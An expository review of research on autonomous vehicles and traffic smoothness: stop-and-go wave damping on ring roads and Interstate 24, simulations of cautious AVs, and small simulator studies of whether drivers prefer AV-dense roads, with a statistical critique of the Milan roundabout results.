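Stern and colleagues measured hard braking by counting peaks in deceleration above a threshold, which they based on the braking variation typical of stop-and-go traffic. Because this threshold is specific to their experiment, counts from different studies are not directly comparable.

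A higher average speed doesn't improve a road's score on any of these measures. A queue moving at a steady 10 km/h counts as smoother than a motorway where cars vary between 80 and 110 km/h. Travel time has to be measured separately, because a road can become smoother and slower at the same time.

### How a stop-and-go wave forms

Traffic jams can appear with no accident, roadworks or junction to cause them. Engineers call these stop-and-go waves, or phantom jams. In dense traffic, they build up as follows:

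1. A driver eases off for a moment, say from 100 km/h to 95.
2. The driver behind notices a little late, and the gap between the two cars shrinks in the meantime.
3. To get the gap back, the second driver has to slow down slightly more than the first did, say to 94.5 km/h.
4. The third driver faces a bigger dip in speed than the second did, and overreacts in the same way. If every dip is 10% bigger than the one ahead, the 32nd driver behind the first one has to stop.
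5. Cars leave the front of the jam one at a time while others join at the back, so the jam travels backwards along the road.

If each car's dip in speed were 10% smaller than that of the car ahead, the disturbance would fall below 1 km/h by the sixteenth car. Small differences in how people follow each other therefore determine whether a tap on the brakes fades away or becomes a jam.

One steadily driven car can interrupt this process. When the car ahead speeds away from a jam, the steady car does not speed up to keep pace, so a gap opens. When the car ahead brakes for the next jam, the gap closes and the steady car hardly has to slow down. The cars behind it then slow down less too.

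The improvement does not last by itself. In the example above, if a car halved the dip, the dip would return to its earlier size after only about seven more cars. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 simulation study, found that the benefit faded in a similar way. Directly behind a car with a recorded speed pattern, an automated car's speed varied 54% less than a simulated human driver's would have. For cars further back in the line, the reduction was 8% to 17%.

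### One car on a ring

In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan showed that drivers alone can produce these waves. They had 22 cars follow one another round a single-lane circle, and stop-and-go traffic appeared without any junctions or lane changes. Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring, and added one car that could control its own speed while a person steered. They told the other drivers to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened.

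Waves appeared after one to three minutes. The controlled car then began holding a steady speed close to the traffic's average, slowing only when it got too near the car ahead. The table compares the traffic during the waves with the best period while the car was controlling its speed this way.

| Who kept the speed steady | Variation in speed | Hard braking | Fuel use | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
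| Computer, at a speed chosen by an observer | −81% | −99% | −43% | +14% |
| Trained human driver, at a speed chosen by an observer | −50% | −76% | −22% | +10% |
| Computer, working out the average speed itself | −55% | −74% | −28% | −3% |

In the first experiment, hard braking fell from about once every 120 metres to once every eight kilometres. The flow figures imply that average speed rose only from about 23 km/h to 26 km/h.

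Picking the best period makes the method look better than it is, and the increase in flow is the least certain result. In the first experiment, flow was highest after the computer had handed back control. The result also depends on the speed chosen. When the researchers set the car to 8 metres per second, slightly faster than the traffic could go, the waves came back.

The human driver's success shows that the improvement came from a way of driving that a person can learn. An AV will bring the same improvement only if its makers program it to drive that way. The controlled car was not fully autonomous, since a person steered it.

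Waves are also easier to damp on a ring, because the same wave keeps returning to the same controlled car. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, note that the ring experiments had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as real motorways usually have, and that every car travelled below 30 miles per hour.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

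In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers called CIRCLES put 100 cars into the morning rush hour on a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. Nearly all the cars were Nissan Rogues whose cruise control the team had modified. A central computer sent each car a suggested speed, software in the car adjusted it to the traffic ahead, and hired drivers steered. Along a four-mile stretch of the road, 276 cameras recorded every vehicle. The controlled cars were expected to make up about 1 to 3% of the traffic.

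The controllers were on for only 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November, when drivers were more comfortable with them and the data link was more reliable. The traffic waves did not disappear on either day, and the team had not expected them to with so few controlled cars. The evidence for a benefit comes from individual episodes. In one, a wave weakened as two cars with active controllers drove through it, grew as four with inactive controllers did, and weakened again as several more active ones arrived. This is consistent with the controllers damping the wave, but waves also grow and shrink on their own, and two mornings are too few to tell whether the controllers were responsible.

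A week after the test, Fortune (2022) reported that Daniel Work, one of the lead researchers, said the cars had eased congestion. The results the team later published support a more modest claim.

The best measurement, in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), compares the vehicles ahead of one controlled car with those behind it. Over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car, the variance of speed was half what it was in front, so the standard deviation (σ) was about 29% lower. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres back, and speeds were oscillating again at about 600 metres. This was one car on one morning, and the traffic behind it may have differed for other reasons. Still, calculations of how traffic waves grow predict the same fading.

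Ji and colleagues list a 12 to 16% cut in carbon dioxide emissions in a field test of controllers trained by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning). *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the CIRCLES team developed those controllers.

In their own study, Ji and colleagues reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from nine weeks of camera data on the same road and calculated how each could have been driven more smoothly in the same time. Letting the car fall up to 160 metres further behind the car ahead than it actually did cut carbon dioxide emissions by 10 to 14%, depending on the lane. Allowing only 32 metres still cut them by 6 to 11%. The average daily reduction ranged from 2.5% to 17.5% and was lowest on a day when an incident had closed several lanes. Smoothing helps least in the worst jams, which are presumably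 the ones drivers mind most.

### When cautious AVs slow everyone down

The gap that absorbs a wave also uses road space. The two kinds of AV in the Delft simulator kept time headways of 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. A lane in which every vehicle keeps a 1.5-second headway can carry 2,400 vehicles an hour, but at 3.5 seconds it can carry only about 1,030. An AV's following distance can therefore matter more to the flow than how steadily it drives.

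Ahnan and Yun (2026), in *Traffic Flow Analysis in Mixed Environments With Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, simulated cautious AVs on a three-lane toll road in Jakarta.

| AV share | Average speed | Average delay | Traffic volume (vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47 km/h | 54 s | 1,294 |
| 10% | 28 km/h | 91 s | 1,074 |
| 40% | 32 km/h | 55 s | 1,423 |
| 90% | 40 km/h | 16 s | 3,118 |
| 100% | 63 km/h | 20 s | 4,318 |

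On the standard A to F scale for traffic conditions, the road was graded F at AV shares up to 80%, D at 90% and C at 100%. Ahnan and Yun attribute the early losses to conflict between cautious AVs and less predictable human drivers. These grades suggest that a road with 80% AVs would be little better to drive on than one with 20%.

The exact thresholds are not very reliable. Ahnan and Yun gave their human drivers a headway of 5 seconds, which limits a lane to about 720 vehicles an hour. Real drivers follow far more closely. *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured average of 1.33 seconds on an Italian motorway. Much of the improvement at high AV shares may therefore come from removing unrealistically slow simulated human drivers. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because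 at 90% AVs the average delay is less than a third of what it was without AVs, but the average speed is lower.

Other simulations differ on the size of the effect and even its direction. Saljoqi and colleagues review one by Shang and Stern in which idealised AVs raised a road's capacity by up to 7%, while the Level 2 systems on sale could cut it by as much as 35%. In another, Level 5 vehicles shortened travel times by 27%. The results depend mainly on the driving style that researchers assume. For example, *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (2025) reports that a controller designed to damp traffic waves reduced oscillations by up to 47% in a line of ten vehicles, with a stronger effect at higher AV shares.

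### What a driver can notice

Drivers judge whether they are closing on the car ahead partly from how fast it grows in their view. In the 1990s Hoffmann and Mortimer estimated that people start to perceive this when the angle the car fills grows by about 0.003 radians per second. The smallest speed difference a driver can see is then roughly

0.003 × distance² ÷ width of the car ahead

For a car 1.8 metres wide, the smallest speed difference a following driver can see is about 5 km/h at 30 metres and 22 km/h at 60 metres. Brake lights give an earlier warning, but they don't show how hard the car is braking. Drivers' delay in seeing speed changes is one reason traffic waves grow. It also means a driver on a fast road may not see small changes in the speed of the car ahead, and so may not notice when they disappear.

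On the Arizona ring, the cars were only seven or eight metres apart and σ fell from about 12 km/h to 2, so the drivers almost certainly noticed the change. On a motorway, drivers would notice a 29% reduction in σ if it meant one fewer full stop, but perhaps not if it meant slowing to 50 km/h instead of 45.

There seems to be no established threshold at which people notice a change in the smoothness or duration of a whole trip, but the size of the simulated changes gives some idea of which ones they would notice. An earlier simulation by Saljoqi and colleagues found that Level 2 cars lengthened travel times by about 1 to 4%, or 20 to 75 seconds on a half-hour trip. Commuters whose journeys vary by several minutes from day to day are unlikely to notice that. They would notice the fall from 47 to 28 km/h in the Jakarta simulation, which would lengthen the same trip to 50 minutes.

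Drivers who notice a change in traffic may also not know what caused it. Commuters cannot compare the same rush hour with and without AVs, and they do not see a stop-and-go wave that dies out half a kilometre ahead. People in a simulator can compare two kinds of traffic within minutes, so they may detect differences they would miss on the way to work.

### Steady driving seen from behind

A driver who leaves a long gap to absorb the next traffic wave can look inattentive to the drivers behind. Some proposed methods need gaps of up to 320 metres. Ji and colleagues warn that such gaps encourage other drivers to move into them and impatient ones to tailgate, and report that both happened in earlier field tests.

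The speed that would damp a traffic wave can be far below the speed of the surrounding traffic, and driving that slowly can be dangerous and uncomfortable. In *A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment*, Nice, Gunter and colleagues (2024) programmed two cars to follow the recommended speed when other drivers did and to reject it when traffic was moving much faster. This gave up some smoothing to keep the cars closer to the speed of the surrounding traffic.

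Recordings from Waymo's cars suggest that drivers do move into the space AVs leave ahead of them. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.6 metres for the Waymos and 9.6 metres for the others, and the difference remained when they compared cut-ins at similar speeds. These drivers may simply have wanted the lane, rather than being annoyed by the AV. But an AV that slows down to restore its gap also slows the traffic behind it. The simulation in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accounts for cut-ins, with a probability that depends on the gap and the speed of the car ahead, based on data from Interstate 24.

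Saljoqi and colleagues' simulation shows the same tension. They based its human drivers on 160 people who had driven in a simulator. As the AV share rose from 0 to 75%, the human-driven vehicles accelerated and braked more gently. But they also changed lanes more often when the AVs were cautious and kept a 3-second headway. Real drivers might well do the same out of impatience, though the simulated ones could not feel it.

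### From smoother traffic to preferring AVs

The argument for expecting drivers to like roads with many AVs is that more AVs make traffic smoother, and drivers notice this and so prefer those roads.

There is good evidence that autonomous cars designed to damp stop-and-go waves make traffic smoother, at least on a circular track and over a few hundred metres of motorway, but it doesn't extend to AVs in general. An AV that keeps a long gap for safety may make traffic both steadier and slower, and no road yet has enough of them to show which effect outweighs the other.

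There is much less evidence that drivers notice smoother traffic. The ring and motorway tests measured speeds, braking and fuel, and their main results include no ratings from the surrounding drivers. In simulators, as in the Oregon experiment, people show fewer signs of stress behind an AV than behind a human-driven car, but they are responding to the one car ahead, not to the flow of traffic. A ten-person simulator study in Milan recorded both crossing times and smoothness ratings, so the measured changes can at least be compared with what people felt.

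The idea that drivers who notice smoother traffic will prefer it rests mostly on common sense. Work said that less stop-and-go driving would reduce frustration, and few people enjoy a jam. But drivers also want to arrive sooner, and they may dislike being held up by a steady car more than they value the calmer traffic it creates. About as many Americans told YouGov that driverless cars would worsen congestion as said they would ease it.

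People could also prefer an AV-dense road for reasons unrelated to smoothness. They may find AVs easier to predict, assume that a road labelled as having many AVs is safer, or give the answer they think the researchers want. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary smoothness and AV share independently, so that some participants drove through smooth traffic with few AVs and rough traffic with many. Smoothness would explain the preference if participants chose the smoother road whatever its AV share, but not if they chose the road with more AVs even when it was rougher.

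## Experiments that vary the share of autonomous vehicles on the road

Several research teams have had people drive through simulated traffic with different AV shares. Most recorded how people drove, and some also asked how safe or stressed they felt. Two small experiments in Milan also asked drivers which road they preferred.

### What a preference for an AV-dense road can mean

A driver who tries both roads and prefers the one with 80% AVs could do so for several reasons. She may like how the cars behave, perhaps because they leave long gaps and never swerve. In that case she would like careful human drivers just as much, and would stop liking AVs if their makers programmed them to cut in. She may instead like the fact that they are AVs. If she believes that computers drive more safely than people, she may relax among cars with sensors on the roof even when they drive exactly like the rest.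 Or she may like the traffic that results, in which case a wider road would please her just as much and she might not care which cars were AVs.

Real AVs may not drive like simulated ones, and news of a crash can change what people believe about the technology. Traffic flow also depends on how the AVs are programmed.

A choice between 20% and 80% also leaves out the road with no AVs at all, which some people might like best.

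### Ten drivers at a Milan roundabout

Ferrarotti, Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout*, simulated a small roundabout in Milan with four entrances, two of them on main roads. They measured its queues and traffic during six ten-minute periods, then adjusted the simulated human drivers until the simulated queues matched. Afterwards they removed the pedestrian crossings and used correction factors to allow for the missing pedestrians.

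The AVs learned to drive through trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning) and were rewarded for staying close to a target speed and polluting little. Each AV used its own position and acceleration, those of the cars immediately around it, and information about other cars in the roundabout received over a data link. The Milan AVs were therefore a coordinated fleet. A robotaxi in an ordinary city has to use its own sensors to predict what most other cars will do, so a driver who liked the Milan AVs might not like robotaxis.

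Five women and five men took part, aged 22 to 33, with one to 15 years of driving experience. None had used a driving simulator before. They sat in a cockpit on a moving platform, with a 270-degree screen around them, and practised for about ten minutes on a simulated motorway. Each then drove at the roundabout with 20% AVs and with 80% AVs, and answered three questions comparing the two.

| Which road was it? | 20% AVs, definitely | 20% AVs, partially | No difference or cannot say | 80% AVs, partially | 80% AVs, definitely |
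|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother traffic | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Safer | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Preferred overall | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Seven of the ten participants preferred the road with 80% AVs. Eight thought it was safer, six of them definitely, but only five found it smoother. The team published only totals, but at least two people must have preferred that road without finding it smoother, so smoothness does not explain the whole preference. At least one person thought it was safer and still preferred the other road.

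Participants in the experiment by Ferrarotti and colleagues voted eight to two that the road with 80% AVs was safer, but only five to four that its traffic was smoother. In the abstract, the researchers wrongly equate the two findings, writing after the one on safety, "The same result is obtained for traffic smoothness perception." They also describe the five who found traffic smoother as "most of the respondents", when they were exactly half. The journal version, Ferrarotti, Luca and colleagues (2024) in *IEEE Access*, has the same counts and the same sentence in the abstract.

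*Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility in a Roundabout* (2023), a companion paper on the same ten people, more fairly reports that participants "did not strongly perceive a difference" in traffic flow. The journal paper's conclusion also attributes the preference to greater safety and smoother traffic, although none of the three questions asked people for their reasons.

### Half a second at a roundabout

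In a simulated hour with 1,540 vehicles, human-driven cars took an average of 17.17 seconds to cross a roundabout when 20% of the traffic was AVs and 16.63 seconds when 80% was, a drop of about 3%. The AVs' average time fell more, from 17.02 seconds to 15.98.

A driver almost certainly couldn't notice a half-second difference by timing the trip, because how long a car takes to get through a roundabout depends mostly on whether there is a gap when it arrives. If one person's crossing times typically varied by three seconds either side of their average, then even after ten crossings on each road, chance alone would typically make the two averages differ by about 1.3 seconds, more than twice the real difference. The half-second difference also comes from the times of simulated drivers, and the participants' own times may have been different.

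The companion paper gives longer times, 54.29 seconds at 20% AVs and 49.01 at 80%, a reduction of about five seconds, or 10%. The simulation lasted only 100 seconds and timed each vehicle from departure to arrival, so these times probably include the approach road and the queue. The researchers thought even the largest improvement they measured, 12.88% compared with no AVs, would be hard to notice for someone busy steering round a roundabout.

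Crossing time does not measure smoothness, and Ferrarotti and colleagues did not report how often cars stopped or how much their speeds varied, so there is little to compare the answers about smoothness with. Fuel use might stand in for smoothness, because braking and speeding up again burns fuel. The human-driven cars' score for fuel use fell from 0.64 to 0.49 between the two roads.

But that score runs from 0 for the best vehicle in a simulation to 1 for the worst, and the best and worst vehicles change from one simulation to the next. A single car that burns a lot of fuel can lower every other car's score even if those cars use as much fuel as before. The paper's largest reductions, up to 39% for emissions and 36% for fuel, are percentage changes in these scores, not in grams or litres.

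### An earlier trial in the same laboratory

Previati, Mastinu and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic simulation with human in the loop*, had already made the same comparison at a roundabout with three entrances and 40 vehicles. Participants came in from each entrance in turn, once with 20% AVs and once with 80%, and left by the second exit so they had to pass cars waiting to enter. The researchers did not tell participants how many of the cars were AVs.

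Six of 12 people found traffic with 80% AVs smoother than traffic with 20%, four found it less smooth and two noticed no difference. Three felt safer with 20% AVs, three felt safer with 80% and six felt no difference. On overall preference, three chose 20%, six chose 80% and six chose neither. Those answers add up to 15 rather than 12, so the table must contain an error or count some people more than once, and it is safer to ignore it.

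In this trial the higher AV share cut the average time through the roundabout by about 25%, from 6.27 seconds to 4.72. That percentage reduction is eight times the one at the four-entrance roundabout, yet the vote on smoothness was nearly as close as it was there. Either drivers were not responding to the time saved, or the groups of 10 and 12 were too small to show that they were.

Half of the participants who did not know the AV share felt no difference in safety, while all ten in the later trial felt a difference. The later questionnaire, as printed, named the two drives by their AV share, so participants knew which was which when they answered. Some may have assumed that the road with more AVs was safer. But the two trials also had different roundabouts, AV software and participants, any of which could explain the change.

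### Cars that differed only in looks

*Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), by the British research company TRL, reports in full on the GATEway simulator trial, which compared the same two AV shares as the Milan studies. TRL programmed all the vehicles to drive in the same way, so any effect of the AVs had to come from what drivers believed about them.

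The 60 drivers were 48 on average, much older than those in Milan. They sat in a real Honda Civic surrounded by screens that showed the streets of Greenwich, in London. Before the test drives, they read that AVs avoid risk and obey traffic law, and saw pictures of the roof-mounted lidar sensor that would identify an AV. On some AVs the sensor stood on a rack, where it was easy to see, and on others it sat directly on the roof.

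In the main task, participants waited at a give-way line and then drove across a road in front of one of 20 vehicles, all travelling at 20 miles per hour. The gaps between the vehicles grew from half a second to 6.5 seconds, so each driver only had to decide when a gap was long enough. They did this four times, once for each combination of AV share and sensor position.

The average gap drivers took was 4.62 seconds with 20% AVs and 4.42 seconds with 80%. The 0.2-second difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and at that speed it amounts to less than two metres of road. The gaps grew in half-second steps, so two drivers in five setting off one gap earlier would produce the same difference if the rest did not change.

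Drivers did not favor AVs when choosing which vehicle to pull out in front of. When one vehicle in five was an AV, 16 to 20% of their pull-outs were in front of an AV, and when four in five were, 82 to 83% were, which is about what chance would produce. They also did not accept shorter gaps in front of AVs than in front of human-driven cars.

After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how safe, comfortable and frustrated they had felt and how difficult they had found it. None of the four ratings changed significantly with the AV share or the position of the sensor. The study had six times as many participants as the Milan study, so this is fair evidence that seeing more AVs does not by itself make a junction feel much safer.

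The Milan drivers were not necessarily responding to the way their AVs drove. TRL's participants rated each drive separately, whereas those in Milan had to compare the two drives directly. Direct comparison is better at revealing small differences, but it can also lead people to find a difference where there is none.

### What drivers told TRL

TRL interviewed 20 of the participants and collected written comments from the other 40. Most said it made no difference whether a car was an AV. They had looked for a long enough gap, or had been too busy to notice what was coming. A few had looked for AVs. One woman wrote that she felt she "could pull out in a smaller gap than normal" in front of them. Another trusted the human-driven cars more, but thought she was probably wrong to.

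In a second task, participants had to overtake a slow car on a dual carriageway, and could either cut in ahead of an approaching vehicle or wait for it to pass. They cut in on 36 of 240 drives when that vehicle was an AV and on 9 of 120 when it was human-driven, which is twice the rate. However, four people accounted for nearly half of the cases, and TRL did not test the difference statistically. One of the four cut in only ahead of AVs. He said that AVs "dropped back when you pull out", but the human-driven cars did the same, which suggests that expectations can strongly colour what drivers see.

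Several participants thought AVs would be good if every vehicle were one, but expected trouble from a mixture. They said that an AV would not flash its headlights to let someone out, and that people would cut in front of AVs and get impatient when AVs kept to the speed limit. A person with this view might rank a road with only AVs first, a road with none second, and any mixture last.

Comparing a road where 20% of vehicles are autonomous with one where 80% are cannot show whether people dislike mixed traffic for its own sake, because the two roads are equally mixed. If the vehicles are in random order, two neighbouring ones are of the same kind 68% of the time on either road.

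The trial is also nearly ten years old. TRL assumed that none of its drivers had ever dealt with an AV on the road, which would not be a safe assumption in San Francisco or Wuhan today.

### Following more closely as the AV share rises

In the largest of these experiments, at the University of Padua in Italy, 160 people drove among AVs that behaved either cautiously or aggressively. The AVs made up 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the traffic, and some were recognisable as AVs while others looked like any other car. The participants drove for 12 to 15 minutes on a two-lane motorway. They were aged 19 to 65, with an average age of 26. Another 18 people dropped out with motion sickness. Saljoqi and colleagues used the recorded drives for a traffic simulation they published in 2025.

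Saljoqi, Orsini and Rossi (2026) analysed how closely these people followed the vehicle ahead. The table gives the change in their average time headway compared with traffic without AVs.

| AV share | Among aggressive AVs | Among cautious AVs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −11.1% | −9.9% |
| 50% | −8.6% | −16.6% |
| 75% | −13.2% | −17.3% |

For someone who normally stays 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, a cut of 17.3% is about a quarter of a second. The participants also matched that vehicle's speed more evenly as the AV share rose, with the variation in relative speed falling by 4.5%, 5.2% and 6.2%. This happened whatever the AVs looked like and however they drove. Since it happened even when the AVs looked like ordinary cars, recognising them cannot explain the improvement. The improvement was small, though, and people may not have noticed it.

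Saljoqi and colleagues also found that stress and comfort helped explain the link between the AVs and people's driving. As with the acceptance models, this analysis cannot show whether comfort led people to follow closely or following closely made them comfortable.

Other simulator studies have also found shorter headways. In *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023), participants drove the same route three times with different shares of AVs. The AVs followed closely, kept strictly to their speed and reacted fast. As the share of AVs rose, participants also followed more closely, kept a steadier speed nearer the limit, and pulled away faster at traffic lights. The researchers suggested that the cause was social contagion, in which drivers pick up the habits of the traffic around them.

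Contagion cannot be the whole explanation. In a study by Stange and colleagues, which Saljoqi and colleagues review, the AVs stayed at least 2.75 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, more than twice the minimum for the human-driven cars. Drivers who copied them would have left longer gaps, but drivers followed more closely as the AV share rose from 0 to 75%. At the two higher AV shares, the Padua drivers also closed their gaps more among cautious AVs than among aggressive ones. People may find a steady car easier to follow closely, as the Oregon experiment suggested, or a slow one may make them impatient. Drivers who find AVs easy to follow would probably like a road with many of them and impatient drivers would not, although both would leave the same gap.

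### When drivers gain from the AVs' caution

Penn State University's *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (July 2026) looked at which drivers change how they drive. Its 36 participants turned left across oncoming traffic and changed lanes in a simulator with AV shares of 0, 25, 50 and 75%. The AVs drove defensively, and the researchers classed the participants as aggressive, moderate or defensive drivers.

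As the AV share rose, aggressive drivers became bolder in both situations, and moderate drivers only when changing lanes. Defensive drivers did not change significantly in either. A two-page precursor, *Driving In Mixed Traffic* (2023), suggested that aggressive and moderate drivers might take advantage of AVs as AVs became more common.

After every trial, participants also rated how safe and how anxious they felt. The paper's abstract reports no separate result for these ratings, only that the effect of the AV share depended on driving style. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had about a dozen people, so a group that appears not to change may include people who do.

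These results suggest another reason drivers might like how AVs behave, though not one a city would want to encourage. Aggressive drivers may enjoy a road with many AVs because most of the cars give way to them, but the passengers in those cars would like it less. One of TRL's participants thought owning an AV could be frustrating because other drivers would keep cutting in front of it. A survey of only human drivers could therefore find rising enthusiasm for AVs while rides in them got worse.

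### Which vehicle is in front

A driver's average following gap can change even if their habits don't. If someone always stays two seconds behind an AV and one and a half seconds behind a human-driven car, their average gap rises when they follow AVs more often.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*. They recruited 63 drivers, aged 18 to 45, through emails to students at the University of New South Wales in Australia. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and took four trips of about eight minutes on a simulated motorway. Automated trucks, each 15 metres long, made up 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the other vehicles, in a random order for each driver.

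Drivers spent 28.5% of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead at a truck share of 20%, and 18.1% at a share of 80%. This drop probably reflects more time spent behind trucks, rather than automated vehicles making people more careful. Time behind trucks rose from 8% to 48% of all following time, and drivers kept further back from trucks than from cars at every share. They were within 1.5 seconds for 13% of the time they followed trucks and 28% of the time they followed cars. The researchers found no significant change as the truck share rose when they looked at cars and trucks separately.

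The change in which vehicles people followed accounts for about 6.4 points of the 10.4-point fall in time at short gaps, although Chen and colleagues concluded that it explained the whole fall. In their model, each extra ten percentage points of time behind a truck went with 1.6 points less time at short gaps, and time behind trucks rose by about 40 points. The remaining four points could be chance, or a small change in habits that 63 people were too few to confirm.

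The same reasoning applies to the Padua results. If drivers there had only kept a shorter headway behind each AV, the effect should have roughly tripled as the AV share rose from 25% to 75%, because they would have spent about three times as long behind AVs. The cut in headway grew from 9.9% to 17.3% among cautious AVs and hardly grew among aggressive ones, so most of the change was already present at the 25% share. That looks more like a change in how people drove overall than a reaction to each AV in front, unless the share of time they spent behind AVs was very different from the AV share of traffic.

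Chen and colleagues' results may have more to do with trucks than with automation, because every vehicle they added was an automated truck. They note that people on real roads have tended to follow vans and trucks more closely than cars, the opposite of what they found. Distances also look too short in a headset, and the back of a truck fills much of the view.

Participants' workload ratings, heart rates and rate of near-collisions with the vehicle ahead did not change with the truck share. Only where they looked changed much. Trucks took up 21% of the time they spent looking at vehicles at the lowest truck share and 74% at the highest, while the total time spent looking at vehicles stayed about the same.

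Stable differences between drivers accounted for 52 to 61% of the variation in the main driving measures, while all the experimental conditions together accounted for 2 to 10%. With each successive drive, as they gained practice, participants followed 0.13 seconds closer on average and their heart rates fell by 1.6 beats a minute. Chen and colleagues randomised the order of the drives, so they could correct for this. The Milan papers do not give the order of the two drives, and participants who took the 80% drive second may have felt safer partly because they had got used to the simulator.

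### What the designs can separate

| Study | People | AV share | What set the AVs apart | What people rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrarotti and colleagues | 10 | 20%, 80% | Learned, coordinated driving | Smoothness, safety, preference |
| Previati and colleagues | 12, by most of the tallies | 20%, 80% | Learned driving | Smoothness, safety, preference |
| TRL | 60 | 20%, 80% | A sensor on the roof | Safety, comfort, frustration, difficulty |
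| *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* | 36 | 0 to 75% | Defensive driving | Safety, anxiety |
| Saljoqi and colleagues | 160 | 0 to 75% | Driving style, and in some cases appearance | Stress, comfort |
| Chen and colleagues | 63 | 20 to 80% | Trucks in groups of two or three | Workload, motion sickness |

The largest studies did not ask participants which road they preferred, and those that did ask had about a dozen participants or fewer. TRL's design isolates the effect of the type of car. The Padua design comes closest to separating that effect from the effect of how the cars drive, because it varied the AVs' appearance and driving style separately. The researchers did not hold traffic flow constant while changing the AVs in either study, so drivers who liked the quicker journey would give the same answer as drivers who liked the AVs.

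The effects of an AV's appearance and its driving behaviour are easier to separate with one car than with a whole road of them. In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah had people follow a single vehicle that looked like either an AV or a human-driven car and drove like either one, in all four combinations. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the results, drivers kept shorter gaps behind AVs, both when moving and when stopped.

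The same four combinations would work for a whole stream of traffic. If drivers preferred the road on which 80% of the cars drove like AVs, even when every car looked human-driven, they would be responding to how the cars drove or how the traffic flowed. If they preferred it only when the cars looked like AVs, their beliefs about AVs would be the more likely reason. Researchers could add Milan's question about overall preference to a study like Padua's with almost no extra work.

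### Lanes for AVs only

Some planners propose reserving a motorway lane for AVs and leaving the others to human drivers. Chen and colleagues tested three such lanes and a motorway without one. Each reserved lane was beside a 1.5-kilometre stretch where traffic joined and left. The lane either extended beyond that stretch, matched it exactly or covered only the middle of it. Participants kept to the ordinary lanes.

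Drivers took between 57.8 and 59.4 seconds to get through the stretch, whichever layout they had, and the researchers could rule out differences of more than about five seconds. Average workload scores were 29 out of 100 with the longest reserved lane, 37 with none and 44 with the shortest. These workload differences were not statistically significant, but the study had 63 participants, and the team had calculated that it needed 116 to detect a medium-sized effect. A long reserved lane may make driving beside it easier, but it would take a larger study to find out.

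Near-collisions showed a similar pattern, with 1.5 per 100 kilometres beside the longest lane, 4.9 where the lane began and ended exactly at the junctions, and 3.2 with no lane. The differences were again not significant. The pattern is plausible because merging trucks and merging cars have to change lanes in the same place if the lane begins at a junction. Chen and colleagues treat it as an idea to test. Their questionnaires covered workload and motion sickness, so they do not show whether people would want such a lane or resent losing it.

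Stated-choice surveys are a natural way to measure whether people prefer roads with many autonomous vehicles (AVs). Respondents choose repeatedly between two described options, such as a 25-minute road with mostly human-driven cars and a 28-minute road with mostly AVs, and the researchers vary the times, tolls and AV shares. From these choices they can calculate how many extra minutes of travel people would accept to have more, or fewer, AVs around them. Because the survey states the journey time, researchers can separate a preference for AVs from a preference for quicker trips. Respondents would still have to imagine the traffic, whereas a simulator would let them experience it, so the two methods would work best together.

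The closest evidence of a stated preference so far is that 38% of Oregon participants wanted a separate lane for AVs. These participants might support AVs on the motorway but still choose the lane without them.

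## What a small simulator study can and cannot show

Ferrarotti and colleagues tested ten participants in Milan. Eight thought the road with 80% AVs was safer than the one with 20%, seven preferred it overall, and five found its traffic smoother while four found it less smooth. The researchers called their conclusions tentative because the sample was small.

### Could chance explain the votes?

A sign test gives p-values for votes like these by treating each vote as a fair coin toss and leaving out anyone who noticed no difference. Ten tosses can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Exactly eight heads come up in 45 of them, nine in 10 and ten in one, so the probability of eight or more is 56 ÷ 1,024, or 5.5%. A vote of eight to two for the other road would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.11.

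Ten tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads in 176 of 1,024 possible outcomes, a probability of 0.17. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.34 for overall preference. On smoothness, nine people split five to four, the closest split possible, so the p-value is 1.

The same reasoning gives a confidence interval. Suppose that a share *s* of all drivers would find the AV-dense road safer. The probability that at least eight out of ten would say so is

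45*s*⁸(1 − *s*)² + 10*s*⁹(1 − *s*) + *s*¹⁰

This probability is 2.5% when *s* is about 44%, which is the lower end of the 95% interval. At the upper end, about 97%, the probability of a result of eight or fewer is 2.5%.

| Question | Votes for the road with 80% AVs | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 8 of 10 | 0.11 | 44 to 97% |
| Preferred overall | 7 of 10 | 0.34 | 35 to 93% |
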